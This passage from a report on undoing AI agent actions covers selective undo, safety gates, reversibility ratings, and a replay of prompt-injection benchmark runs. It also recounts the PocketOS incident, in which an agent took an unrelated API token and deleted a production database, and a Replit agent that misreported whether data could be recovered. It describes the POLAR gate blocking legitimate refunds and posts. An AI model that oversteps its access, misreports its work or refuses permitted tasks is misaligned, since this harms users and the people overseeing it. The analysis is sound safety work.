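| 10:20 | A colleague raises the postage | 60 days | 6 dollars |
| 10:30 | The owner restores the saved copy | 30 days | 5 dollars |

The owner has corrected the returns period but has also brought back the old postage. The page now matches the saved copy, so a test that compared only those two would pass. Nothing warns the colleague, and the shop undercharges for postage until someone notices.

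The owner wanted a selective undo. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on a data versioning system, defines this as the result we would have if the mistaken operation had never run but all the later ones had. Here, that result is 30 days and 6 dollars.

The simplest protection is conditional restoration, where the software restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit. At 10:30 the file has changed, so the software leaves both the new postage and the agent's mistake in place and passes the problem to a person.

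A three-way merge can often fix the mistake as well. It compares both the saved copy and the current file with the version the agent left at 10:01:

- The returns line differs from that version only in the saved copy, so the merge uses the saved 30 days.
- The postage line differs only in the current file, so the merge keeps the new 6 dollars.
- If the colleague had also rewritten the returns line, it would differ in both, and the merge would leave the decision to a person.

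Waghmare and Sufi tried all three methods on four versions of a text file. When nobody had edited the file after the agent, every method restored it exactly. In the eight cases where somebody had edited it, restoring the whole copy always erased the later edit, while conditional restoration always kept it but left the agent's edit in place. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the two were in separate paragraphs, and deferred in the four where they overlapped.

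*Baseline* points out that later operations may depend on the one being undone. In the shop example, if the colleague had added "our 60-day policy also covers sale items" further down, the merged page would contradict itself.

In these tests, the edits happened one after another. In practice, someone might save the file between the software's check and the restoration. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that could guard against this by giving each file a version number. Every write must include the expected version number, and the system rejects the write if the file's number has changed.

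However, a version number shows only that something has changed. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of an agent waiting for approval to refund 80 pounds under a limit of 100. The refund is still justified if the limit falls to 90 or the customer changes their display name, but not if the limit falls to 50. The version number changes in all three cases. Similarly, a strict version check could block an undo because a colleague corrected a comma.

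In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with simulated agents that change their own settings and tools. In each of 300 tasks, a legitimate change followed the one to be undone. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time because it always erases the later change. Restoring only what the first change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the later change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when the later change affected a different item in the same part of the system, such as the same list. Undo programs written by a language model did worse, succeeding in 243 and 131 tasks respectively. If the harness can save the old values and put them back directly, there seems little reason to have a model write the undo.

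### Git, databases and browser tabs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. They chose the 16 scenarios to check particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undoing a tool call works in general.

A Git commit adds a set of changes to a project's history. The tool that makes commits has an R1 rating, and its documented undo is a "soft reset", which moves the history back one step without touching the files. The reset worked for ordinary commits. When Git was partway through merging two branches, the reset restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's.

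In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had just created usually restored the original database. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained, which supports the tool's rating of R2 instead of R1. If a colleague had added a row to the new table, deleting the table also deleted that row, and the database again matched its original state.

The tool for updating rows commits each update before it returns, so the database's own rollback command cannot undo it. Waghmare and Sufi reversed updates by saving the old value and restoring it only if the agent's value was still there. For example, if the agent raised a price from 20 to 25 dollars, the reversal would set it back to 20 only if it was still 25. This worked even when another row had changed in the meantime. When the same row had changed, the reversal left the newer value in place.

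Whether an agent can undo closing a browser tab can depend on the page. Reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three browsers, while a text box that saved every change locally lost nothing in any of them. The Safari tests ran on the desktop and the others ran without a visible window, so the browser itself may not explain the difference in the plain text box results.

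### How far to trust the ratings

MCP servers can describe their tools with annotations. Four of these are yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Applications must therefore treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

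Many servers and applications make little use of the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a sample of 1,000 code repositories to estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step of their own, though the margin of error is wide (43% to 88%). They also examined 41 applications and software libraries that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the user had to approve a call.

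Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes and compared them with the ratings for 481 tools. The two disagreed on 118 tools (24.5%). Most of the agreement came from tools that only read. Of the 178 tools rated as changing something, only 83 got the same class from the hints. No combination of hints translates into R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 tools in that class differed. Following the hints would skip an approval that the ratings require for 20 tools and add one that they don't require for 41.

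A disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong, because the ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi later reviewed 150 of them and assigned a class to 148. Of these, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. An AI system had proposed 139 of Sufi's ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review was far from an independent check.

The 51% match rate probably makes the drafts look worse than they are, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting the results by the size of each class would give about 74%. The R1 result is more worrying, because an R1 rating lets an agent change something without asking. The review kept only 1 of the 31 R1 ratings and moved 15 tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. An operator should probably test an R1 rating before relying on it.

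The classifier also passed all 738 checks of its rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks test the code but provide little evidence about whether the ratings are correct.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

To estimate how often the classes would interrupt an agent, Waghmare and Sufi replayed logs of 2,158 runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their software went through the recorded calls without rerunning any agent and counted the times each policy would have paused for approval.

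Their main policy adds a rule that once the agent has read any data in a session, every call that could send data out becomes R4 unless its destinations are on an approved list. They compared this session guard with a simple read/write rule that requires approval before changes.

The attacker succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs with an attack, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular call.

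| Policy | Attack calls paused, of 29 | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard paused 11 more cases than the simple rule only because it treated page fetches as possible leaks, since the requested address can carry private data. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetches as ordinary reads, the guard paused 18 of the 29 cases, the same number as the simple rule.

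That protection is worth nine extra approvals, but both policies interrupt often. Under the session guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have needed no approval. Saving files in advance, so that some edits became R1, removed just one approval from the harmless runs. The benchmarks contain few private file edits, so R1 might prevent more interruptions in an office.

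A pause also doesn't mean an attack would have failed, because the user might have approved the call. Ray proved for gates in general that you can't tell from the logs of an agent whose calls were never blocked what it would do after a refusal.

### Searching for an undo before allowing the call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) is a gate that looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse a proposed tool call. It blocks the call if it can't find a good enough sequence.

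For each set of tools, a person first writes down how each call could be undone. They give each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 to show how confident they are in it.

| How the call can be undone | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | None among the airline tools | w |
| The same tool can reverse it under some condition | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
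| Another action offsets it at a cost | Changing a flight for a price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| It can't, because the call uses something up | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It can't, because the effect goes outside | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR does the following:

1. It reads the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls.
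2. It looks up possible undo steps for each proposed call, starting with the last, and discards any whose conditions don't hold.
3. It combines the steps into sequences and scores each sequence π by its weakest step u, so that φ(π) = min φ(u).
4. It allows the call if some sequence scores at least 0.80. Otherwise, it replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal and logs the reason.

For example, a flight change with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76, so POLAR blocks it.

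POLAR doesn't execute the undo sequence or fully simulate the state after the call, so it can approve a call based on an undo that wouldn't work. Git's soft reset, for example, looks like a working undo but fails when someone tries it. An undo that would work now may also fail later if a colleague changes the same record.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models and three sets of tasks. The table shows average scores for four of the models, where 1 is perfect.

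| Agent | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no gate | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

On the airline tasks, POLAR helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. Across all three sets of tasks, it raised the average in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task set. Many of the losses on the shop tasks probably came from blocking legitimate requests, since a customer may well want a return or exchange even if it is hard to reverse. With GPT-OSS-120B, POLAR blocked 150 attempted returns and 103 exchanges because it treated them as effects outside the system.

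The airline gains may come from blocking changes rather than from the search. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. None of the airline tools has one, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. The margins of error overlap, but the result fits the earlier finding that τ²-bench's airline tasks often reward an agent for changing nothing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit beyond cautious blocking, and that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

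### A file edit, a refund and a public post

Neither study tested these three calls side by side, so the table applies each system's rules to them.

| Call | Reversibility classes | POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | R1 with a saved copy, so no extra approval; otherwise ask | Allow, if its entries include a way to write the old text back |
| Refund 50 dollars | R2 or R3, so ask | Probably block |
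| Publish a post | R4, so ask | Block |

For the file edit, the classes require the harness to confirm that it has saved the old text. POLAR only needs an entry that marks the edit as reversible, so something else has to keep the old text.

The refund's class depends on how the shop would get the money back. It could be R2 if the shop can recover the money itself at a known cost, or R3 if the customer has to agree to pay again. POLAR could allow the refund if someone had listed a new charge as a cheap enough way to offset it. But POLAR treats returns in the shop tasks as outside effects, so it would more likely block the refund.

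Both systems treat the post as irreversible. A user can still approve it under the classes, but the version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues evaluated refuses it even if the user asked for it. They also built a version that asks for consent, but withheld its comparison results because their records conflicted.

Asking for approval suits refunds better than blocking them, since paying refunds is part of a support assistant's job. A shop with hundreds of refunds a day couldn't approve each one, but if it can justify an R2 rating, it could approve a daily budget in advance and have staff review only the refunds that would exceed it.

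## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. For about two days, PocketOS didn't know whether it would get its recent data back, because only its hosting company, Railway, could find out.

Most of the evidence comes from PocketOS and Railway, and each had some reason to blame the other. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day. Railway later published its own account of the request it received and what it did afterwards. Press reports largely repeat one or both accounts, so Crane is the main source for what the agent did before it contacted Railway.

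### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for an API token, a key that lets software act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request.

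Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The deletion took 9 seconds and also removed PocketOS's backups of the volume. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

Railway's account agrees on the main facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine and that Railway treated the request like one from any automated script. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API call deleted the volume immediately.

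The two accounts differ over the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that this token had access to the whole account but that narrower ones existed. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment of a project, so Crane's claim is too broad. But the document lists no ordinary token limited to a particular operation, such as changing domains. Abdelwahab accepts that the process of creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

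A Railway customer had made much the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using the same API call to delete the wrong one of two volumes and losing a production database. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The danger therefore affected people as well as AI agents, and at least one person at Railway knew about it.

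### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presented the reply as a written confession, and many headlines repeated the word "confession".

The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a language model generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. This conversation included the deletion, rules against destructive commands and a demand for an explanation, so a model could well produce an apology like this one whatever had caused the deletion.

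Some of the reply can be checked. Crane says the rules it quotes match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it had looked up how Railway's volumes work before deleting one, but could not confirm that the model had "guessed" anything.

The mistake it described is possible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The delete call removes the volume and all its data, so someone who confused the two could delete more than they intended. Abdelwahab offers a similar explanation, that the agent thought deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway presumably received only the request, so this too is an interpretation.

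### Two recoveries, a day apart

Reports of the recovery seem to conflict because they describe different days.

| Day | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the volume, and Crane alerts Railway within ten minutes | Crane |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS is running on the three-month-old backup, and after 30 hours Railway still can't say whether it can recover the rest | Crane |
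| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the data | Crane and Railway |

Tom's Hardware (2026) first reported that the deletion had wiped out months of data, which was true as of Saturday. A few days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, "apparently in full".

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes. Cooper counts from when he and Crane connected on Sunday. Crane had contacted him publicly on Friday, and by Crane's account Cooper had replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". PocketOS therefore waited roughly two days for the restoration.

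How much data Railway recovered is less certain. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has "all their data", but doesn't say which copy Railway restored or how old it was. Railway keeps the backups that customers schedule and its own "disaster backups", stored elsewhere in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that at least some still existed. According to a reply to another customer, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway used a snapshot. By itself, a snapshot would omit any bookings made between the time it was taken and the deletion. Railway very likely recovered nearly all of the missing three months, but only its own statements support the claim that nothing at all was lost.

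PocketOS had been running on the old backup since Saturday, so any new bookings existed only in that copy. If Railway had replaced it with the recovered database, those bookings would have been lost. Neither company has explained how they combined the two databases.

### What the restored data couldn't repair

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the database on Sunday made some of this work redundant, but it couldn't undo Saturday's disruption.

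Stripe also continued to bill PocketOS's newest customers, whose accounts were missing from the old backup. Crane expected fixing the mismatch to take weeks. The recovery presumably shortened that, but someone still had to check what had happened in between. Crane had also contacted lawyers by then.

The deletion did not meet two of the three conditions for an exact restoration. Only Railway had the authority to restore the data, and outsiders had already acted in response to its absence.

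### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups and plans to make the access level of each token clearer. Two weeks later, Railway listed point-in-time recovery for Postgres, the kind of database in several of these cases. Customers who have switched it on can restore a database to its state at any moment in roughly the last four weeks.

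The 48-hour delay doesn't cover every way of losing data. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume, which empties it without removing it, deletes all its backups. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026), a customer who had replaced a volume, learned that the grace period applied to deleting the original but apparently not to wiping it. After a database command destroyed the tables but left the volume intact, docrocket-mad was told that Railway can't reverse individual commands unless the customer has made backups.

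The delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon received a message that a volume had been deleted, found it still listed and kept repeating the request. An agent in the same position might try to get rid of the volume another way, such as by wiping it. A message that the volume will be deleted in 48 hours would make this less likely.

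### Which safeguards would have helped?

Nobody can rerun that Friday with a different safeguard, so the answers below are counterfactual judgements.

Replacing the agent's final answer with a stock refusal would not have saved any data, because Railway had deleted the volume before there was an answer to check. It could even have delayed Crane's response if he first learned of the deletion from the agent's own report, since the refusal would have replaced that report.

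**A gate on the call** would probably have prevented the deletion if it covered shell commands. The agent used curl, a general program for contacting web services, so a gate on named deletion tools would have missed the request. A rule against any command containing "volumeDelete" would have caught it and blocked little legitimate work, since a coding agent rarely needs to delete storage. But the agent could have bypassed that rule by accident, for instance by running the request from a script.

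Asking a person to approve the command might not have been enough. The request identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", so a busy developer wouldn't have known from the request that the volume held production data. A useful approval step would look up the volume and show its name, environment and when someone last used it. Crane wants Railway itself to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. That would cover every route to the API, including scripts.

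**A narrower credential** would have prevented the deletion if it could only change domains, which is what Crane needed it for. Limiting the token to one environment might not have been enough. Railway should have refused to delete a production volume with a staging token, but if the domains belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production and could still have deleted the volume. Keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read it would also have prevented the deletion.

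**Delayed deletion** would almost certainly have saved the data. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, and Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. As Abdelwahab described it earlier, that system sets a deletion time and marks the volume. Railway also emails the customer a link for restoring the volume. With the same delay on the API, PocketOS could have used that link on Friday without waiting for Railway's staff. Its service might still have gone down for a while, and the delay would have helped much less if the agent could also have used its token to end it early.

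An independent backup would have limited the loss, though it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to export the database regularly and store the copy elsewhere, and gives the example of a daily export at 03:00. With that schedule, if the agent had deleted the volume at 21:00, PocketOS would have lost 18 hours of bookings instead of three months.

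According to the guide, customers can keep these exports in separate storage on Railway or with another company. For PocketOS, another company would have been safer, because the agent's token had access to everything in the Railway account. The guide also recommends practising a restore and recording how long it takes and how old the copy is. Railway's own disaster backup was in effect independent and seems to have been good enough, but PocketOS couldn't use it without Railway's help.

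### Other cases of lost data

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted data from a production database belonging to a user, the investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. An agent's claim that data can't be recovered should therefore be checked as carefully as its explanation for the deletion. Replit's chief executive said the company had since begun automatically separating development databases from production ones.

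The Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a potentially worse loss. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air.

Backups help after a deletion because the harm comes from missing data. If the agent at PocketOS had instead published the rental customers' names and bookings, Railway could not have undone the disclosure by restoring the records.

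| Case | Effect | What came back | Who could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An agent deleted production data | The data, after manual recovery | The user |
| antjanlaban, 13 April 2026 | A person deleted the wrong volume | Nothing reported | Only Railway, if anyone; its employee called the deletion permanent |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | An agent deleted the production volume | All the data, according to Railway | PocketOS for data over three months old, Railway for the rest |
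| docrocket-mad, May 2026 | A database command destroyed the tables | Not reported; the customer was attempting a recovery | The customer, from a copy of the database's files |
| Television edit | An agent reportedly wiped a finished season | Nothing reported | Not reported |
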